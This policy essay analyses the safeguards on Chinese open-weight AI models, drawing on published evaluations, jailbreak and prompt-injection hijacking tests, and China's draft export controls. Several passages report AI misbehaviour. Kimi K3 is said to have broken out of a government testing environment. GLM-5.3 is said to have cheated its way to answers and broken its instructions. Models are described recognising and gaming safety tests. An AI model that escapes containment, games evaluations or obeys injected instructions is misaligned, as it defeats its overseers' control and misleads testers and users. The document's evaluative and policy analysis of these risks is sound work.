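Money is probably the smallest obstacle to a state adding these safeguards. A state can easily afford a filter that adds 1 per cent to the computing bill, or a test that costs a million dollars. Expert staff are scarcer, and in China so are good chips. These shortages make elaborate tamper-resistant training harder to justify than filtering.

Filtering also suits a backer that wants to please people, because it does not make a model refuse more often and ordinary users may never notice it. Chinese developers already have practice, since content law shapes what they put into their training data. *Position* (2026), a paper about the dual uses of safety techniques, warns that the same filters can suppress any information that someone dislikes. The overlap between safety filtering and censorship makes filtering easier for Beijing to adopt but could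 reduce foreign trust, because a user who finds a gap in a model's knowledge of biology cannot easily tell whether the motive was safety or politics.

However, a developer has to filter the training data before training begins. MBZUAI built the first K2 Think on a finished Qwen model, so it could not have used this safeguard, whatever its budget. Many of the institutions and ministries that adapt free models are in the same position and depend on whatever filtering the original developer did.

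Lost ability matters more to a backer that wants prestige, particularly in hacking, where the dangerous skill also attracts publicity. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws and published its scores. A developer could avoid some of the loss by making two versions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests this for closed models, with a filtered version for the public and a full one for trusted users, and finds that the developer can restore the missing knowledge with fairly few resources. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that concentrate dangerous knowledge in a few of the model's parameters, so that the developer can remove them before release. Tse and colleagues say that this has worked only at small scale so far. A state might like having two versions, since its own agencies would keep the better model, but foreign ministries might object if they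 learned that theirs was weaker.

Delaying the release of the weights by two weeks loses little goodwill, but a delay of several months could lose a laboratory its place among the leading open models, and perhaps the chance to make a good announcement before a summit. Withholding the weights altogether is worse for a state that has promised other countries a copy nobody can switch off, because it would have to break that promise. A company that sells access to its model can still charge for its API if it withholds the weights, and may even earn more.

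The claim that motive is irrelevant because no safeguard lasts is close to true for refusal training, too strong for data filtering, and wrong for withholding the weights. Data filtering can leave an attacker without enough of the right material even when computing is cheap, although nobody has shown that it would hold in a leading model. Withholding needs no new technique and works as long as the weights stay secret and nobody else publishes an equal model. Özcan and colleagues warn that this last condition often fails, because one company can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. Motive still matters where the condition holds, because withholding is then the most durable safeguard and anyone seeking influence has the most reason to avoid it.

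## What safeguards the released models actually had

The strongest Chinese open models of 2026 refuse most plainly harmful requests, but testers easily got two of the newest, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, to help with attacks. One would expect this from developers that pay for visible safeguards but not robust ones. It is much harder to tell whether a wish for influence explains the weak safeguards, because both companies mainly want revenue.

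The published tests measure different things. Capability tests measure what a model could do for an attacker. Refusal tests measure whether it refuses when someone asks openly for that help, and jailbreak tests measure whether it still refuses when the user tries to get around the refusal. High capability makes a safeguard failure more dangerous, but it is not itself a safeguard failure.

### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

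The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had published five reports on Chinese open models by August 2026. Its harshest finding on refusals is about DeepSeek. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, one DeepSeek model refused none of CAISI's requests for help with cybercrime, which ranged from taking over webcams to conducting romance scams, while comparable American models refused almost all of them. CAISI tested several DeepSeek models, and the article's example may be the worst of them.

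CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and reported on its abilities and censorship, but not on whether it refused harmful requests. The model was no better at hacking overall than OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, scoring higher on one benchmark (50.5 per cent against 42.2) and lower on another (40.0 against 49.5). Both models were well behind GPT-5, so weak safeguards on Kimi K2 Thinking could do only limited harm.

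When CAISI asked K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In English the figure was 7 per cent, and in Spanish and Arabic the model was hardly censored. Moonshot may have focused its censorship on the language that matters most to Chinese regulators, or the model's Chinese training text may have contained more of the official line. Either way, a model designed to spread Beijing's views abroad would presumably do so in English too. Just Security says CAISI has found that this agreement increases with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Chinese. K2 Thinking's low English figure doesn't fit that pattern well, though later models may differ.

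### GLM-5.2

The most detailed public test of safeguards is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu released the model on 16 June 2026 without publishing any safeguard results.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking and gave each a clearly malicious purpose, because many hacking tasks are also legitimate work. It tested GLM-5.2 on them without jailbreaks, then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers.

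GLM-5.2 responded very differently when the prompts stated no bad intention. CAISI gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model has to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, and it refused none of them. The sample is small, since a model that randomly refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept all ten about one time in 18. But it is enough to show that refusals were not a serious obstacle.

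GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models tested.

GLM-5.2 did best against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document so that a model working on the user's behalf will carry them out. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. Just Security's general complaint that Chinese models are unusually easy to hijack was therefore already somewhat out of date.

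This pattern fits the market argument well. Customers have reason to demand protection against hijacking because a hijacked model harms them. An attack on someone else's browser harms a stranger, and GLM-5.2 did not resist such requests unless the user admitted to bad intentions.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and the American models under different conditions, so the comparison is less fair than it looks. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu might use on its hosted service, but it tested the refusals of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with their filters on. The results show how each product would respond to a user, but they do not show which company trained its model more carefully.

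CAISI ran the capability tests with the American models' filters switched off. ExploitBench scores are the share of 16 milestones a model reached across 41 flaws, and CTF-Archive is a set of 285 hacking puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

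CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a model Anthropic had released four months earlier.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Just Security describes this as UK AISI's first separate assessment of any Chinese model. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with other models on ExploitBench. That benchmark measures how well a model can build an attack, so K3's score does not by itself show whether its safeguards would hinder someone trying to use it for one.

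Just Security lists a lack of guardrails among the features K3 shares with its Chinese rivals, but the model it cites as refusing nothing is DeepSeek's.

In August the American firm Frontier Security said that K3 had broken out of a British government environment for testing hacking skills. The firm blamed insufficient controls, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The same article mentions similar incidents with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so this kind of failure is not limited to Chinese or open-weight models.

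### GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. Zhipu had let the model practise hacking in controlled environments, and Axios reports that it scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. That was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 scored.

Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and others to monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company said these measures could distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs or teaching security. Only the training carries over when someone downloads the weights.

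In Anthropic's tests of the safeguards, simulated attackers using simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt were independent and had a 64 per cent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 95 per cent of the time.

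Fasano and colleagues conclude that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. That is fair when it comes to people who make an effort, but it may be too harsh about casual misuse, since even a removable refusal stops people who ask once and give up.

GLM-5.3's weak refusals matter more than GLM-5.2's did because the model is more capable. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reports that it came close in exploit tests to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected defenders. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking in an assessment published on 17 September and quoted by Fasano and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超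 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found a separate problem. GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks, and in other tests it broke its instructions. Breaking instructions could directly harm customers, so if the market argument is right, Zhipu will try to fix this.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

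Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and, unusually, said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the announcement a frank account of how Moonshot measured the model's skill at writing working exploits and cut it before releasing the weights.

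An ordinary user would hardly notice this safeguard, though it would lower Moonshot's scores on the hacking benchmarks that Zhipu was advertising. It also helps when a refusal fails, because the assistant is less capable. But Maier points out that K3.1 Pro appears to be K3 with further training. If so, Moonshot suppressed a skill the model had already learned, and an attacker may find it easier to restore that skill than to teach the model something it never knew.

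A study from the research organisation FAR.AI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests, but that its refusals failed when users tried to get round them (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

### Nine launches out of 857

Outside tests cover only a few models. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases is the broadest evidence of what the developers themselves did. According to October 2026 news reports citing the firm's newsletter, nine of the 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch.

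| Releases from 2021 to 15 September 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All those reviewed | 857 |
| No published safety test result found | 813 |
| Published result for that specific model | 31 |
| Published result at or before launch | 9 |
| Of those nine, covering how safely the model behaves | 4 |
| Of those nine, covering hacking or biological abilities | 3 |

SemiAnalysis defined "risk assessment" loosely. According to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), it accepted any published result on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities, provided the result was for a particular version of a model. A single refusal score would therefore qualify, while even a rigorous unpublished test would not. Another 16 models got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. People interested in an open model would probably have downloaded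 it by then.

The count covers nine Chinese companies, which China Economic Review lists as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. It includes no American companies, so it cannot show that Chinese developers publish less than American ones, although that is Just Security's view. It also includes ByteDance, whose main models are closed, and the published totals do not separate open releases from closed ones.

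The sample includes years when models could do little damage and few developers anywhere tested them for it. Those years may make the overall share with no published result, 94.9 per cent, look worse than recent practice. But the share was almost as high, at 93 per cent, among models that reason through problems step by step, which are mostly recent.

China had no rules requiring developers to test their strongest models for dangerous abilities, so it could not have thrown such rules out to beat Silicon Valley, as Antipov alleges in a headline. SemiAnalysis concludes, more mildly, that Chinese regulation concentrates on services already in use and does little to slow the development of new models.

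Companies that host the models have not filled the gap in safeguards. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only large provider that has publicly claimed to have tested DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", which leaves evaluation to the customer.

### The testers' interests

Most reports of weak safeguards in Chinese models come from people with a reason to publish them. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts exports to China and could forbid American companies to host Chinese models. Just Security's article recommends using test results as evidence for such restrictions, and also calls for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers". Its author, who once led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of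 its release, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders deliberated. Political appointees can therefore affect which results the public sees and when.

Anthropic has a commercial interest. It sells closed models and had kept Mythos Preview from the public, so the news that a free rival was unsafe supported the case for both its products and its release policy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open models that are very good at hacking. OpenAI competes with Zhipu too.

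These interests are a reason to check the results, not to dismiss them. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, which it would have left out if it were writing propaganda. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Japan's institute has no model to sell, though its government is an American ally. Anthropic's range of 64 to 100 per cent most needs an independent check, because a small change in the technique or scoring could change it a lot.

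Zhipu has defended its release policy, though it is unclear whether it has answered Anthropic's figures. Baptista and Chen report that at the launch, Zhipu argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have strong defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. Hugging Face's experience supports this argument, because it used GLM-5.2 after a break-in when closed models had refused to help. It also suggests that Zhipu may have wanted the model to accept work like CAISI's ten exploit tasks because defenders do such work too. Moonshot may have answered its own critics by releasing K3.1 Pro.

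### What Chinese testers found

Chinese evaluators, who have no obvious interest in making Chinese models look bad, have also found weaknesses. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, reported on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists two as high risk, nine as medium and four as lower than medium (three "low" and one "controllable"). The tests appear to have assessed the models as programming tools, so the ratings may not apply to requests for help with weapons.

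CAICT withholds model names in most of its reported results, which protects companies from embarrassment but also prevents buyers from using them to choose the safer model. However, ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that CAICT published new results every quarter, while SuperCLUE-Safety, another Chinese benchmark, had not added any models since January 2024.

In July 2026 a data company called Dongbi and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published a test of how safely language models handle specialised questions about science and technology. 新华网's *大语言模型“安全体检”报告为AI治理提供参考* (2026) reports that some of the models still had several weaknesses in certain contexts. Chinese authorities were also preparing an official safety benchmark that month. The problems it addresses include data leaks and false answers, both of which a paying customer would notice (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety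 benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which is a problem for all these testers, Chinese or foreign. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never doing this to doing it nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. The newest models may therefore refuse less often in real use than their good test scores suggest. Bad scores are more trustworthy, because recognising a test is more likely to make a model behave well than badly.

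### Visible safeguards and the exceptions

The results mostly fit the theory that developers work on the safeguards people notice. GLM-5.2 refused requests when the user stated a criminal purpose, but accepted the same kind of work when the user didn't. K3.1 Pro refused almost everything that a journalist or an official might use to test it. Zhipu and Moonshot have evidently improved on the DeepSeek model that refused nothing, but they have improved most on the safeguards that are easiest to see.

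Two decisions fit this pattern less well. Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, which an expert quoted by Baptista and Chen took as a sign that Chinese management of open-weight risks was becoming more sophisticated. But the delay was also good publicity, and the safeguards it produced failed most of Anthropic's tests. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking ability is the better counterexample, because the company gave up something programmers value to prevent harm that falls mainly on strangers.

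Moonshot may have made the cut because of regulation, fear of a scandal or real concern about safety, and a single release is not enough for outsiders to tell which. Governments had tested K3 in public, American officials were considering sanctions, and eight days before the announcement China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malicious code. A company preparing to sell shares would want to avoid trouble with either government.

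It is also possible that Zhipu and Moonshot tried to build robust refusals and failed, since nobody yet knows how to make refusals survive a determined attack on published weights. A bad test result alone is not enough to tell whether a developer spent nothing on refusals or spent a lot on a method that did not work.

### Separating the motive from everything else

Chinese open models differ from closed American ones in openness, budget and regulation as well as in motive. Other models share some of these features with GLM and Kimi, such as Google's open Gemma family and ByteDance's closed Doubao family, so comparing them might show which feature matters.

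| Compared with GLM and Kimi | Open weights? | Developer's budget | Under Chinese rules? | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss and Gemma | Yes | Much larger | No | Also commercial |
| Doubao | No | Much larger | Yes | Also commercial |
| K2 Think and Jais 3 | Yes | Unclear | No | State-funded, not reliant on sales |

None of these groups differs from GLM and Kimi in motive alone.

The comparison with gpt-oss suggests that openness explains much of the weakness in the released models' safeguards. OpenAI's own retraining test also removed gpt-oss's refusals, although the company had money, expertise and a business to protect. OpenAI did better by running that test before the release. Zhipu could have tested its hosted model in the same way, but it is unclear whether it did. It is also unclear how gpt-oss and Gemma would perform on the jailbreak tests that GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro failed. CAISI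 compared gpt-oss with K2 Thinking only on ability, and it compared GLM-5.2's refusals with those of closed American models. Testing the American open models with the same requests would show how much of the gap is due to hosted filters.

Budget probably explains some of the rest. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which would not pay for many teams of biologists and professional hackers. But the contrast between Zhipu and Moonshot, a startup in the same city and under the same rules, seems to reflect different priorities. Zhipu could afford to train GLM-5.3 specially for hacking, while Moonshot spent some of its effort on making its next model worse at hacking. The two companies made these choices within ten weeks of each other.

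Doubao could help separate the effects of openness from those of Chinese regulation, since it is closed but subject to the same rules. If closed Chinese models were as poorly documented as open ones, openness could not explain the lack of published safety results. The SemiAnalysis count includes ByteDance's releases but gives no breakdown, so it shows only that publishing such results is rare across all nine companies. K2 Thinking's results in Chinese suggest that developers do respond to legal requirements, which until now have focused more on political caution than on resistance to misuse.

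The evidence on motive is the most limited. Zhipu and Moonshot are both mostly commercial, so their weak safeguards show that wanting revenue does not guarantee strong ones, but not that wanting influence makes safeguards weaker. DeepSeek depends least on sales, and the finding that one of its models refused nothing would fit the argument that wanting influence weakens safeguards. So would the finding that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had better refusals in biology than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. But the argument predicts a difference in robust safeguards, and these tests compared visible ones.

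The evidence from the Gulf models is also inconclusive. K2 Think's refusals were weak and Jais 3's were strong, though the same state-funded university backed both. A Qwen model from Alibaba, the most commercial of the leading Chinese developers, tied with one version of Jais 3 on HarmBench, so a company and a state-funded institution can evidently produce equally good visible safeguards. It is unknown whether either model would keep refusing after someone retrained it.

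## Whether government review can replace market pressure

Buyers seldom ask for robust safeguards, but a government can require them. In the model with two kinds of safeguard, the ordinary influence-seeker spends nothing on robust ones because it bears only 4 per cent of the harm and wins no users by preventing it. Suppose a regulator forbids the release until the influence-seeker has spent $4 million on robust safeguards. That spending reduces its own share of the harm by about $1.3 million, so complying costs it a net $2.7 million. It will comply if the release is worth more to it than that, even if it doesn't care about harm to others.

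A state seeking influence would have a conflict of interest in regulating releases that it wants to happen. China's government already makes developers test chatbots offered at home, but not weights that people abroad can download.

### What a chatbot in China has to pass

China's main regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They must keep their services from producing terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, pornography, and content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. If a service could influence public opinion, as a popular chatbot can, the company must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities.

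A 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, turns these duties into a test with pass marks. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and people check a sample of the answers, at least 90 per cent of which must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. MBZUAI's K2-V2, which refused so many harmless questions, would probably have exceeded that 5 per cent limit.

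Much of this concerns politics because the Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the drafting, also polices what people publish online, and it extended its existing content rules to a new kind of publisher. The first group of risks in the standard is violations of "core socialist values", and a company's worst legal danger is probably a chatbot that embarrasses the Communist Party. The standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. But its bank of test questions can't show whether a model that refuses today would still refuse after someone retrained it.

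These duties apply to whoever runs the service, not to the model. If a company in Jakarta downloads Qwen and offers it to Indonesians, neither that company nor Alibaba has to pass the Chinese test for that service.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, addresses the problem of open weights more directly. It warns that flaws in an open model pass to the models built on it, and that criminals can use such a model to train harmful ones. It also lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of AI. However, the framework is guidance, so a developer can ignore it without breaking the law.

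Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised to test their models before release as part of safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. SemiAnalysis's count of nine published results at launch means that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company kept these promises, though it does not prove that any company broke them.

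### Three tiers and a list of barred models

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed a system for open-source technology with three tiers. Cheung and Wang summarise it as follows:

- for basic and general-purpose technology, the developer would file information with a regulator;
- for strategic and frontier technology, it would face real export controls and a security assessment;
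- for core technology that bears on national security, it would in principle not publish at all, or only within a tightly controlled circle.

Most of the disputed models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, would presumably fall in the middle tier. Chen's proposal would therefore require the government to assess finished models like these before they are published, which no Chinese rule now requires.

Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants the government to keep a list of models that nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, or could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. This proposal has the advantage of judging a model by what it can do. But taken literally, the part about computer systems would bar almost every strong programming model, since finding bugs and finding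 security flaws take much the same skill. A workable list would need a threshold and someone to test each model against it.

Others doubt that there is much to control. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing China's strongest models changes little, because most people lack the computers to run them on a scale that would threaten China's national security, and the United States, which has the computers, also has better models. This is a fair answer to fears about a rival state, but a weaker one to fears about a criminal gang, which could do a hospital a lot of damage with one rented server.

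Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that Chinese officials began closed-door meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June 2026. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and the state planning agency took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company citing Reuters, officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of Chinese model technology an offence under the National Security Law, and restricting the funding of AI startups. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, adds that officials discussed training data and chip designs.

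So these officials were worried in large part about theft and leaks. A government with that worry wants to keep valuable technology from foreigners, and it can do that without making any published model safer.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published their proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue that China has used since 2001. Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. Nobody may export a technology that the catalogue lists as prohibited, and a company needs a licence to export one listed as restricted. According to CSET, which has translated the 2025 edition, other Chinese laws and regulations, rather than the catalogue itself, describe how officials decide whether to allow a restricted export.

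Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out several of the AI items from the draft's annex. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first two conditions can give different answers for the same model. A common estimate of training operations is

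C ≈ 6·N·D,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. Many very large models use only a small part of themselves at a time. One with 3 trillion parameters that used 60 billion for each token, and trained on 40 trillion tokens, would need about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a seventh of the first threshold, but the model would still be restricted for its size. The third condition catches smaller models that perform unusually well. It also depends on what rivals do, so a model could drop out of the top ten, and perhaps out of the controls, while its developer waited.

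None of the three conditions measures danger directly, so a model that ranked twentieth in general ability but was excellent at hacking could meet none of them.

Other proposed controls relate more closely to misuse. The ministries would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding security flaws. They would also restrict exports of advanced agents, which Token Runner's reading of the annex defines as systems that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and call on at least 200 tools. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministries would ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. They would also ban exports of large models trained on "core data", the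 Chinese legal category for the data that matter most to national security, and restrict exports of models of any size trained on less sensitive "important data".

The exemptions are at least as important for open weights. The announcement excludes any technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. For new releases, the commerce ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences, so companies could export more or less as soon as they had reported it (*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) includes both points in its summary.

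The spokesperson also promised "more convenience and support" for exports needed for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making among members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based organisation founded in July. China could reserve easier access to unpublished technology for members, which it cannot do with published weights. The spokesperson did not say how much easier access would be.

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register with the commerce ministry before it sells ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. It asks mainly for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. These questions don't cover safety tests, and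 they suit a sale better than an upload to Hugging Face, where anyone can download the model for free.

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within six days of the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to state television. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered some of its models, according to Token Runner, which adds that registration is not a licence. Two registrations in six days suggest that registration is a quick administrative step. The companies may have tested those models thoroughly beforehand, but the ministry's published requirements did not oblige them to.

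The ministries took comments until 15 November. They had published no amended draft or final catalogue by 28 October, and it is unclear whether they have changed the terms for open release since the comment period closed.

### One model, three ways abroad

If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, it would cover a 3-trillion-parameter successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3. K3 itself, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is also above the size threshold, but the rules would not apply to it because its weights are already public. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 is above the threshold too, whether it has the 2.4 trillion parameters reported at its preview or the 3.5 trillion given in TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*. The draft would therefore affect the successors of China's best-known open models.

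Moonshot could first sell access to the new model through its API, which would not require an export licence. The spokesperson said the controls on model exports do not cover API calls, apps, websites or online software that use a restricted model, or a lightweight version that runs on a customer's own device. With API access, the weights stay on computers Moonshot controls, so foreign customers receive the model's answers but not the technology.

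If Moonshot published the weights instead, it would be exporting a restricted technology. It would need a licence, but an automatic one.

The hardest route would be to install the model on a foreign bank's servers. The spokesperson said that installing a restricted model overseas does count as a technology export, and that only lower-risk arrangements, such as a Chinese company's own cloud abroad, could get an automatic licence. For the bank's servers, Moonshot would have to make an ordinary application, which officials could refuse. The application might have a better chance if the bank were in a WAICO member state and the project qualified as technology sharing.

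| Route for the new model | Export approval needed | Safety test mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an API, app or website | None | No |
| Weights published for download | Automatic licence | No |
| Installed on Moonshot's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | No |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence | No |

The API gets the least scrutiny, which is reasonable as far as misuse goes, because Moonshot can still monitor requests and close accounts. The other results are harder to defend on safety grounds, because officials would look more closely at one bank, whose name and purpose they know, than at a release to everyone in the world, including people who want to steal from banks.

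The exemptions also give Moonshot an easy way to avoid the ordinary licence. It could publish the weights under an automatic licence and install them for the bank the following week, when the technology would already be public. The controls would then cover only the unpublished tools or training methods that the bank needed, if any, and not the model itself. A company that had planned to sell a private copy would therefore have a reason to publish the model first, which would undermine the rule if officials wanted fewer dangerous weights in circulation.

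The ban on malicious-code technology might close part of this gap. Automatic licences presumably apply only to restricted technologies, since nobody can export a prohibited one. If the ministries counted general-purpose models that can write working attacks as malicious-code technology, Moonshot could not publish such a model at all, and the result would resemble Huang Li's list. If they applied the ban only to tools built for the purpose, the ban would not cover a model like GLM-5.3. EconoTimes reported that GLM-5.3's weights were already public when the draft appeared, so the exemption for public technology would protect those weights under either reading.

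### How Washington draws the line

Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the June US order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models treated access to a hosted model as an export. Beijing's draft explicitly excludes that kind of access. Chinese developers can therefore assure foreign API customers that the proposed controls would not cut them off, which is valuable after Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its latest models.

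Both governments have nonetheless been less strict with open weights. The American licensing plan of January 2025, which the government withdrew before it took effect, covered advanced closed weights but not published ones. In August 2026 the government told leading AI companies that its new security review of frontier models applied only to closed models for now, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). Eight days later IT Home, citing Wired, reported that the review would almost certainly extend to open weights within months.

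Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right points. For a government with authority over the developer, the obvious point is publication, because the weights cannot be recalled afterward. Before October, Chinese law did not clearly provide a procedure at that point. Beijing now has one but has not yet used it to ask about safety.

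### Guarding against misuse, or protecting the free release

The spokesperson's first reason for the draft was to keep AI safe and controllable. Malicious-code technology could help someone attack critical infrastructure, and in the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities" it could endanger humanity as well as China. This sounds like concern about misuse, including misuse abroad. Beijing was also taking the subject more seriously in general at the time. AsiaOne reports that in September China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

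The procedure could also become stricter without a new law. Once companies have to report their releases, officials will know which models are coming and can stop granting some of them licences automatically. According to CSET's translation, the existing catalogue's grounds for restricting exports include human health and safety, so a safety test would fit within them.

The government would also be able to test the models. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a defence of the draft, points out that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one does not require training it again. Research institutes and government departments can therefore examine models they could not have built. This is right, at least for ordinary tests, and CAICT already runs some every quarter. It also removes the best excuse for granting a licence without a test. The same article says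 clear numerical thresholds would focus limited official effort on the real risks, yet models above those thresholds would get licences automatically when their developers published them.

The other reading is that the ministries exempted free release because it is how China gains influence. The terms for WAICO members fit this reading well. So does Yuyuan Tantian's account of the long-term aim, which is for more multilateral cooperation mechanisms to gradually recognise or connect with Chinese rules, giving China a greater say in governing technology. The WAICO terms also treat countries differently, by favouring members of a Chinese-led organisation, although the article presents China's thresholds as objective, in contrast to American controls that sort countries into friends and rivals.

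The exemption may have explanations other than influence. The ministries consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies before they published the draft, and two lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that it reflected many of the companies' concerns. The ministries might have written the same clause just to spare exporters paperwork or to keep domestic developers sharing their work. A state seeking influence might just as well have required a safety certificate, which it could use to reassure foreign governments.

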